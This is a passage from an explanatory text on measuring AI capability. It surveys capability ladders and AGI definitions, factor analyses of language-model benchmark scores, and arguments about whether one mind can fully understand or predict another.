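A perfect copy could also fail. Suppose a person is undecided about some questions and would answer "yes" to each nine times out of ten. If the person and an exact copy answer independently, the probability that they agree on any one question is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so they would probably disagree on about 18 of 100 such questions. The third party should therefore ask whether the copy's answers differ from the original's more than the original's own answers would differ from one round to the next. That second difference is hard to measure in a person, who remembers the first round, but easy to measure in a program that can be restarted from a saved state.

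Yampolskiy suggests that the test might indirectly detect consciousness too, by revealing similar experiences. This is doubtful, because the patient with the chip would also give all the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough to show consciousness. The test is also valid only for a short time, since under Yampolskiy's one-fact rule a single question makes the original and the copy different minds.

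When both minds are digital programs, it is simpler to pause them and compare their files bit by bit. An exact match is stronger evidence than any interview. Questioning is most useful when the original is a living brain, but the examiner then also has to decide how much difference to allow.

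## How do capability ladders rank AI systems?

A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels for classifying AI systems by performance. Origin and substrate don't affect the level, so a brain emulation and a language model that did equally well at the same tasks would share one. Since no system is equally good at everything, every ladder needs a rule for combining many abilities into one level, and different rules can put the same system at very different levels.

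### One person, a thousand people

Hall's *Kinds of Minds* compares AI first with individual people and then with large groups. A hypohuman AI is less capable than a person. "Diahuman" describes the phase in which AI is crossing the range of human ability. Hall preferred this word to "human-equivalent" because AI could already beat people at chess but still lagged behind them at reading. An epihuman AI is slightly more capable than any individual. Hall likens it to the ten smartest people you know, each copied a hundred times and all willing to work on the same project. A hyperhuman AI would be like a thousand epihuman AIs acting as a single mind, and as productive as the whole human race.

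Two of Hall's terms describe what an AI is like rather than how capable it is, so an AI of either kind could be clever or stupid. Engineers build a parahuman AI around how people think and behave, while an allohuman AI has different senses or motives from ours.

Hall also pictures an epihuman AI as one very bright person who has a thousand times as long for every task. He expected a human-level program to become a thousand times faster within ten years from hardware improvements alone. This requires the speed of hardware at a given price to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the program would be only 32 times faster after ten years.

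Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer. These forms suit different tasks. A thousand people can check a thousand-page proof in the time one person takes to check a page, but they have no such advantage in a calculation where every step depends on the one before. A fast mind would do both jobs quickly. Just as a thousand dogs would not discover algebra, extra speed or extra minds may not be enough if a problem needs an idea that no human could have.

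Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are different ways to be far above human level, so they can't be used to rank systems below that level. He also thought a system of any one form could eventually build systems of the other two.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

The best-known ladder comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. The paper grades a system's performance against that of adults who have the relevant skill. It compares a system's English writing, for example, only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

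| Level | Performance required | Narrow example given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue and AlphaGo |
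| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish and AlphaFold |

A second column of the original grid applies the same levels to general systems, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some.

The calculator is at Level 0 because the paper doesn't count it as AI, although one of the paper's own principles is to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it. The calculator outperforms everyone at long division, so by the percentile rule it should be superhuman at a narrow task. Level 0 therefore depends on the kind of machine rather than its performance.

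In a September 2023 ranking that is now a historical record, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at Level 1 of the general column. They rated the best language models Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics.

The paper grades autonomy separately, on a scale from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At levels 1 to 4, the AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, respectively. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't require it. For example, Stockfish is superhuman at chess, but someone who trains against it is using it as a collaborator.

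### Degrees of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that dividing systems into narrow and general is too coarse, because forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They use six grades of generality. A G.0 system can do nothing, and a G.1 system has mastered one task, such as a single game. G.2 covers a set of closely related tasks, G.3 several domains that call for different abilities, G.4 most domains of human thought, and G.5 all of them.

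They also grade autonomy, goal complexity, and efficacy, which is how directly a system can change the world. On their scales, a Waymo self-driving car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, with access to tools. The two are level on goal complexity, and the car is less general (G.2 against G.3). Ranking one above the other overall requires deciding how much each dimension should count.

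Researchers also have not settled which dimensions to use. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways to measure how far a system counts as an agent. Its five dimensions leave out generality but include learning and consistency over time, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade separately.

### Scores and profiles from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which arranges abilities in a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score,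 and a score of 100% means AGI. Testers award points for specific tasks, such as recalling a story or inferring an unstated rule from feedback.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, one of the weaknesses that Morris and colleagues had noted in the models of 2023. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and remember what was learned.

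*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that Morris co-wrote, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

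Under this framework, testers would give a system and a large sample of people the same many tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions. They would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall level. Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems and do not score any real ones. They say that current tests leave large gaps, especially in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

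### One system on six scales

Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile of adults on eight of these faculties and at the 30th on the other two, learning and memory. For simplicity, assume that cognitive tasks divide evenly among the ten faculties, that the system is equally good at every task within a faculty, and that its percentiles are the same whichever adults we compare it with.

| Scheme | Result | Reason |
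|---|---|---|
| Hall | Diahuman | All its abilities fall within the human range |
| Bostrom | No form of superintelligence | Some people can match it at everything |
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4 or Level 1 | "Most tasks" has no fixed meaning |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4 or G.5 | "Successfully" has no fixed meaning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 90% | Strengths cannot earn extra points |
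| Burnell and colleagues | A profile with two significant weaknesses | Two faculties are below the human median |

The Levels of AGI paper gives the most surprising result. The system performs at the 99th percentile on 80% of tasks. If 80% counts as "most", the system is Exceptional. If the rule requires 90%, some learning or memory tasks must count too, and the system reaches only the 30th percentile on those. That is too low for Competent, so the system drops three levels to Emerging. Morris and colleagues mention 90% as an example but don't set a figure, saying only that it will probably be very high and below 100%. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

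The other schemes are less sensitive to this choice. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the system clearly succeeds in most domains. It succeeds in all of them only if the 30th percentile is good enough, and they set no threshold. For Burnell and colleagues, a system lacks the generality of human intelligence if it falls behind people on even one faculty.

The score from Hendrycks and colleagues needs an extra assumption because it counts tasks, not percentiles. If the two weak faculties correspond to memory storage and memory retrieval, and someone at the 30th percentile can do half the tasks in each, the score is 8 × 10 + 2 × 5 = 90%. The other eight faculties, though at the 99th percentile, score no higher than they would at the level of a well-educated adult.

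Under equal weighting, a system that can do none of the memory tasks could still score 80%. Reynolds (2025) objects to this in *From Checklists to Clusters*. In his example, an AI that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage gets nine points from the two domains. He doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain new information between sessions. Very large context windows (the text a model can take into account at once) and searches of outside files can hide this lack of memory.

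One can penalise gaps by combining the scores differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models using a generalised mean with a range of exponents, p. This mean raises each score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, it is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give low scores more influence. GPT-5's domain scores give 57% when p is 1 and about 49% when p is 0.5. When p is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the single zero for memory storage reduces the total to zero. These totals differ only because each value of p reflects a different assumption about how far one ability can make up for the lack of another.

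### Which people and which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that the term "human-level" has no defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine abilities. On this account, calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use.

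The problem with "most tasks" can be made precise with one of Majumdar's measures, the highest performance, θ, that a system reaches with probability at least 1 − δ on a randomly chosen task. For the system in the example, θ is the 99th percentile if δ is 0.2 but the 30th if δ is 0.1. θ also depends on the mix of tasks. If learning and memory made up 21% of tasks instead of 20%, θ would be the 30th percentile even with δ at 0.2. Majumdar argues more generally that very small changes in the mix can remove a system's claim to be an AGI. The example is unusually sensitive because it sits exactly on the threshold. For a system at the 99th percentile on 95% of tasks, a small change in the mix would not lower θ at either value of δ.

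The two DeepMind papers partly specify what Majumdar says is missing. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. One reason to prefer skilled adults, Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?*, is that employers rarely hire people at random.

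The meaning of a percentile depends on which people a ladder uses for comparison. Suppose that one adult in 20 has some skill and that all of them are better at it than everyone else. A system at the 99th percentile of all adults is then only at the 80th percentile of skilled adults, because the top 1% of adults are the best fifth of the skilled group. It would be Exceptional on a ladder that uses all adults but Competent on one that uses skilled adults. Beating the median adult at reading X-rays means almost nothing, but beating the median radiologist would be impressive. Results from ladders that use different comparison groups are therefore not interchangeable, even when each comparison is clear.

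### Abilities that people lack

Measuring AI systems against humans also leaves out abilities that humans lack. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems already have some, including perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They expect to add more as systems develop. Morris and colleagues allow for non-human skills at Level 5, reasoning that a system with a skill nobody has must outperform everyone at it. Their examples include decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals.

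This gives unusual abilities a place on the ladder but does not measure them. Human percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. If one chess program always beats the world champion and another always beats that program, both are at Level 5.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use chess to argue that the human standard is misleading. They say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, since ordinary computers play far better. They argue that evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed, and that our intelligence seems general to us because we do not notice what we cannot do. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and could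 also learn tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it mainly by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain, like a Turing machine, could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but a ladder needs only a list of tasks that matter to people, and failing at most conceivable problems has little bearing on how a system does on that list.

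Their argument for specialisation has a similar weakness. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem, and add that effort spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But the tasks on a ladder are finite and often related, so learning one can help with another. Specialised systems, such as chess engines, may still be better where cost or accuracy matters most. Majumdar's objection also applies to the proposed measure, because how quickly a system learns new tasks depends on the tasks chosen.

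### Ranking a model or a system

A language model usually runs inside a harness, software that gives it instructions, carries out its commands and manages the information available to it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose its parts and a test of the model alone may not predict how the product behaves. They admit that the same model will then seem more intelligent in a better harness, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.

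A model's score can differ greatly depending on the harness used to test it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness the foundation uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

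Both results are legitimate. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival in the same harness, and the 99.9% score shows what Astra can achieve with software suited to it. But a ladder that required 90% on this test would place Astra on different rungs depending on the harness. A similar problem arises for the company with 5,000 copies of one agent. A ladder could rank either a single copy or the whole fleet, which might finish projects that no single copy could.

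Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures. They rank systems by capability rather than by how companies deploy them, so a system's level does not depend on laws or customers, but it can overstate what an ordinary user will get.

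### Who awards the levels?

Google DeepMind, which wrote two of these schemes, also builds AI systems. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a definition from an organisation with a stake in the result may be true but is less suitable as a public standard. The paper proposes auditing who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies and checks results, and who may revise it. The answers matter more if contracts or laws depend on the label.

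The same paper shows that whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it applies six approaches to the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only an approach based on task performance supported the claim. Approaches based on levels, human psychology and learning efficiency did not. An economic approach needed evidence about AI replacing workers, and the sixth rejected the question. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is an illustration rather than a validated result.

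DeepMind's first ladder placed Google's own Bard at Level 1, the same level as its competitors. Burnell and colleagues ask for private test questions, which systems cannot have seen in training, and for an independent party to audit the tasks and results. An audit could catch leaked questions or careless marking, but it would not settle which faculties belong on the list or how many of them count as "most".

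Outsiders also set their own thresholds. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* declares that Astra has reached AGI, meaning the first of four stages in a definition the consultancy published 13 months earlier. Although both use the word "competent", Forrester's claim does not put Astra at DeepMind's Competent level, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

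## Is there one scale of capability or several?

A capability ladder ranks AI systems in a single order. This works well if a system that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and reading too. Otherwise, the order depends on which tests the ladder counts. Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that this was due to a single general ability, which he called g. Researchers have since applied his approach to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of mental tests.

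### How to count dimensions

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers put the columns on a common scale and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Principal component analysis first finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on, until there are as many components as tests. Each component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variation it captures, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. If two tests have a positive correlation of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is 0.8, the first component captures 1.8 out of 2,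 or 90% of the variation. If the tests are uncorrelated, each component captures half.

Factor analysis assumes that scores come from a few shared factors plus something specific to each test, such as confusing instructions. The usual equation is x = Lf + e, where x is a model's list of scores, f is its standing on each factor, L contains the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor), and e is the part specific to each test. Principal component analysis has no e, so it treats all variation as if the tests shared it.

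Analysts have to decide how many factors or components to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is stricter. One version shuffles each column of the table separately, many times, so that the remaining correlations are accidental. It then keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than nearly all of their shuffled counterparts.

### From one factor to eight

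Ryan Burnell, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on ten faculties, published an early study of this kind with three colleagues in 2023, and the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published another in 2024. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes both and adds a much larger analysis. Three other studies are *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

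| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, 2023 | 29 | About 30 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the total variance |
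| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | A first component with 90% of the total variance |

The percentages are not all comparable. If 80% of the variance in a set of tests is shared, a factor that explains 72% of the shared variance explains only about 58% of the total.

Burnell's three factors were language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension correlated with language modelling (0.43) and reasoning (0.51), so the factors were not independent. The model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Ilić and Gignac tried to group their tests by human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but found no acceptable model that did so. They settled on a model with a general factor that affected every test and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

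Haznitrama and colleagues found loadings between 0.77 and 0.94 on their single factor. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. The factor explains 89% of the variance for a set of graduate-level science questions and 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The 75% in the table is the average of the ten squared loadings.

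Maimon and colleagues included summarisation, dialogue and ethical judgement among their 44 tasks, and a wider range of tasks can produce more separate factors. But they settled on eight factors partly by using Kaiser's rule, which tends to keep too many. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with six benchmarks, Kaiser's rule would have kept a second component that parallel analysis rejected. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

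Even when two researchers agree on the number of factors, they can disagree about what the factors are. Factors can be rotated without changing how well they fit the correlations, just as a position in a city can be described equally accurately by its distance north and east or by its distance along two diagonal avenues. Researchers therefore cannot use the correlations to choose between rotations. One rotation may give a large general factor and a small contrast between mathematics and reading, while another gives a mathematics factor and a reading factor of similar size.

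### How many dimensions are there in effect?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03.

One measure of the effective number of dimensions is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. Five equal eigenvalues would give 5, and a single nonzero eigenvalue would give 1. Krakauer's eigenvalues add up to 5.03 rather than 5 because of rounding, and their squares add up to about 20.39, so the effective number of dimensions is 25.30/20.39, or about 1.2. Elsewhere the paper describes a rise from 1.3 to 1.9 as newer models joined the sample, which does not fit these eigenvalues for the full set.

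Even with an effective dimension of 1.2, models can change rank from one test to another. Across a wider set of eight benchmarks, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores follow a bell curve, two models chosen at random will swap places between two tests about one time in five, and models of similar overall ability will swap more often.

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science.

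| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| Late 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer proposes that developers first improved their models in the same way, by building larger networks and training them on more data, and later specialised. The last period includes models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may help more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts.

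The fall to 64% rests on only four models, too few to test for a second factor, so Krakauer calls the pattern descriptive. If the true correlation between two tests were 0.9, a sample of four models could easily show a correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 1. The fall from 92% to 80% has somewhat better support, and Krakauer found a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, on all five benchmarks with seven models in each period. But even a sample of seven could easily show a correlation anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.99 if the true value were 0.9.

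The paper offers another reason to think that models have become specialists. After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high score must be balanced by low ones. If the five tests have equal remaining variance, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence for or against trade-offs, although it may still matter which pairs stayed positive. These include the two hardest tests, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, as well as school mathematics and programming.

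### A summary or a cause?

A general factor is a statistical summary of scores that tend to rise together, much as a consumer price index is a summary of prices. The index does not cause prices to rise. Saying that models have a general ability is a stronger claim, because it means that something inside them causes their scores to rise together.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can be strongly correlated without a single general ability behind them. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, and every test draws on a random 80 of them. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so if each skill matters equally, their correlation will be about 64/80, or 0.8. The correlation matrix for five such tests has a first eigenvalue of about 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, which is 84% of the total variance. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that they came from one general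 ability, even though they came from many unrelated skills.

Krakauer's figure of 90% is well above the 40 to 60% typical for human tests, but this does not mean that models have more of a general ability than people do. A sample that mixes early models with much later ones is like a class of six-year-olds and adults. The adults would do better at nearly everything, so the correlations would be high whatever the structure of human intelligence.

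Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive. General improvement over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but not most of it.

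Shared training data could explain some of the rest. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, but a model trained on more or better text than others will probably do better on every test that text covers. The text may also contain the answers to published benchmarks. Developers know which benchmarks others will use to judge them, and a developer with plenty of money and staff can prepare its models for all of them.

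The tests may also be too similar to one another. Haznitrama and colleagues see their single factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and they adapted three tests from neuropsychology to measure something more specific. In one, based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model has to complete a grid of shapes. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average performance on standard benchmarks, but with about ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7. The combined score on all three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average, so the new tests as a group still reflected the general factor.

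A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If five models score between 96% and 98%, mislabelled questions may determine their order, and correlations with other tests will fall even if the models are no more specialised than before. This may have contributed to the fall that Krakauer reports, because average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods with seven models each. Saturation can also hide specialisation, since two models with full marks in school mathematics may differ greatly at research mathematics.

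### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns approaches these questions through construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If a benchmark measures mathematical ability, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other mathematics benchmarks and less strongly with scores on a history quiz. If all tests correlate about equally with one another, there is no statistical reason to treat mathematical ability as separate.

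His data come from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of problems on which earlier models did worse than people. Correlations between tasks ranged from 0.11, for a task about sports and one about working out who is lying, to 0.93, for two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. Parallel analysis supported five factors. A sample of 4,395 models can reveal weak factors that Krakauer's 19 could not, although these models had only 64 distinct architectures and were far from independent.

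Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory. His main objection is that it mostly reflects a model's size, measured by its number of weights. When he included size in his statistical model and put the scores on a logistic scale, three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance replaced the one with 72%. On a logistic scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as one from 50% to 51%.

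The results do not support such a strong conclusion. With the logistic scale but without size, the shares of the three main factors were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The change of scale, not the allowance for size, broke up the general factor. Size also accounted for less than half of the variation in the original factor. Kearns separately removed the effect of size from each task, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% as a share of the 19 tasks.

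It is also unclear that size and general ability are competing explanations. Larger networks may do better on many tests because size gives them some general ability, and controlling for size would then remove part of what researchers want to measure. Similarly, if exercise makes people fitter, removing the effect of exercise from their running times does not show that fitness is an illusion.

A better test of a set of factors is whether they predict results on new tasks. Kearns left out each task in turn and tried to predict the best models' scores on it. His method had smaller errors than one based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Several factors may describe the scores more helpfully than one, but his experiment does not show that they predict better.

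### What a single index can show

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is based on item response theory, a method for marking examinations in which different people answer different questions. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β))), where θ is the model's ability, β is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

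Suppose two models have abilities of 4 and 5, and α is 1. They should score about 98% and 99% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, but 50% and 73% on one with a difficulty of 4. By estimating abilities and difficulties together, one can compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' results link the tests. An index like this is therefore good for tracking overall progress as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them.

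Under the same formula, the model with the higher θ has the higher expected score on every benchmark. The index therefore assumes a single order and cannot show whether there is one. One can test this by checking how far actual scores depart from the formula's predictions and whether the departures form a pattern. Maimon and colleagues describe two models whose profiles across the eight factors differed substantially, even though they had nearly equal ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Someone choosing a model to summarise contracts would do better to look at the profiles.

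An index can also miss an ability that every model in the sample lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both lacked long-term memory storage. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so the test cannot correlate with other tests or affect the factors. The general factor could then account for all the differences between the models even though none of them could remember what it learned the day before.

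## Can one mind fully understand another?

Someone can know all of a system's test scores without understanding the system. Yampolskiy argues that people could never fully understand some minds. Whether he is right depends on whether "understand" means predicting what a mind will do, explaining its behavior, or knowing what it is like to be that mind.

A person can predict behaviour without being able to explain it, and vice versa. You may be able to predict that a neighbour will leave home at eight without knowing why. Chess programmers can explain how their program chooses its moves, but they usually have to run it to find out what it will play.

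### What it is like to be a bat

The best-known argument about knowing what it is like to be another creature is in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel holds that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Most bats find their way by echolocation, shrieking and listening for the echoes. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in our mouths, but from this we learn only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. In Nagel's view, we can reasonably suppose that bats feel pain, fear and hunger, but we cannot imagine what their sonar is like for them.

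Nagel thinks that we cannot form a proper conception of a bat's experience without taking up its point of view, let alone check our guesses about it. The difficulty is a matter of degree. He notes that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, which might help them roughly imagine a bat's sonar.

Nagel argues that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, but he sees no comparable obstacle to studying its brain. Intelligent Martians might learn more about the human brain than we ever will, yet have no idea what it is like to be human. His argument therefore does not limit how well one mind can predict or explain another's behavior. It also applies only to minds that have experiences, so if a chess program has none, the argument does not limit how well its programmers can understand it.

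### Counting states

Yampolskiy bases his own argument on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have far more. He concludes that a human mind could never fully understand those minds.

But a system can have a huge number of states and still be easy to understand. A 1,000-bit counter that starts at zero, adds one every second and returns to zero after its maximum has 2^1000 states, or about 10^301, yet that description explains it completely. The counter is not a mind, but the argument relies only on the number of states. Similarly, giving a mind a longer favourite number adds states without making it any harder to understand.

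A human brain may have more states than this counter, but the same sentence, with a different number in it, would describe a counter with a trillion trillion bits. A very small machine could also predict that counter. To add one, the machine would read the binary digits from right to left, change every 1 to 0 until it reached a 0, change that 0 to 1, and leave the rest alone. It would have to remember only whether it had reached the first 0 yet, so two internal states are enough for a counter of any size.

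The pigeonhole principle implies that a finite mind cannot have a different state for each state of a larger one, let alone store all of those states at once. A 10-bit memory has 1,024 states and an 11-bit memory has 2,048, so at least two of the larger memory's states must share a record in the smaller one. The smaller mind has to leave something out, but this is true of most understanding. A doctor can understand a patient's illness without tracking every molecule in the patient's body.

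The argument would be stronger if it used the length of a mind's shortest complete description instead of the mind's number of states. For some minds, that description is too long for any person to remember. People could still understand how such a mind worked if most of the length came from a list of random facts, but no unaided person could grasp a full explanation if the mechanism itself were that complicated.

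### Are minds that predict each other identical?

Yampolskiy says that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs, for example by continuing a sequence of numbers in the same way. He also says that one mind understands another's function if it can accurately predict the other's output. These definitions are not equivalent, since a nurse can predict that a frightened child will cry at the sight of a needle without crying herself.

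He adds that two minds able to predict each other perfectly would be identical. But suppose that machine A always prints 0, machine B always prints 1, and each stores a correct prediction of what the other will print. They predict each other perfectly, although they never print the same digit. By the definition based on similar outputs, they do not understand each other at all.

Two learning thermostats are too simple to count as minds, but they show how systems can predict each other even when they behave differently. Suppose one has learned to heat a room below 18°C and the other below 21°C, and each has recorded the other's setting. At 19°C, only the second switches on the heating, and each correctly predicts what the other does.

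The claim is nearly right in one case, where each mind outputs only predictions of the other's output. If both are always correct, their outputs must match. But one of them might know a fact that never affects its predictions, and under Yampolskiy's own one-fact rule they would then be different minds.

### An agent that does the opposite

Some limits on prediction apply however intelligent the predictor is. If a predictor tells an agent which hand it will raise, and the agent always raises the other one, every prediction is wrong. Announcing a probability does not help if the agent raises its right hand whenever the announced chance of "right" is below 50%, and its left hand otherwise.

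This is a diagonal argument, like Cantor's proof that no list can include every endless decimal. Given a numbered list of predictors that each forecast the agent's choice for every day, the agent does the opposite of predictor 1's forecast on day 1, the opposite of predictor 2's on day 2, and so on. In a table of these forecasts, with a row for each predictor and a column for each day, the agent reverses every entry on the diagonal, so every predictor on the list is wrong at least once.

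In both versions, the agent must learn the forecast before it acts, either by hearing it or by working it out. A predictor that seals its forecast in an envelope could be right every time. It might also know exactly how the agent works and why any announced forecast would fail. The argument therefore limits which predictions a predictor can announce, but it doesn't limit how well the predictor can understand the agent.

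Many agents also react less perversely to predictions. If someone is told they will raise their right hand with probability p, and they then raise it with probability 1 − p, a prediction of 50% is correct. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) rejects an earlier, informal claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of telling them, noting that control theory already deals with such effects.

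### Rational players who learn

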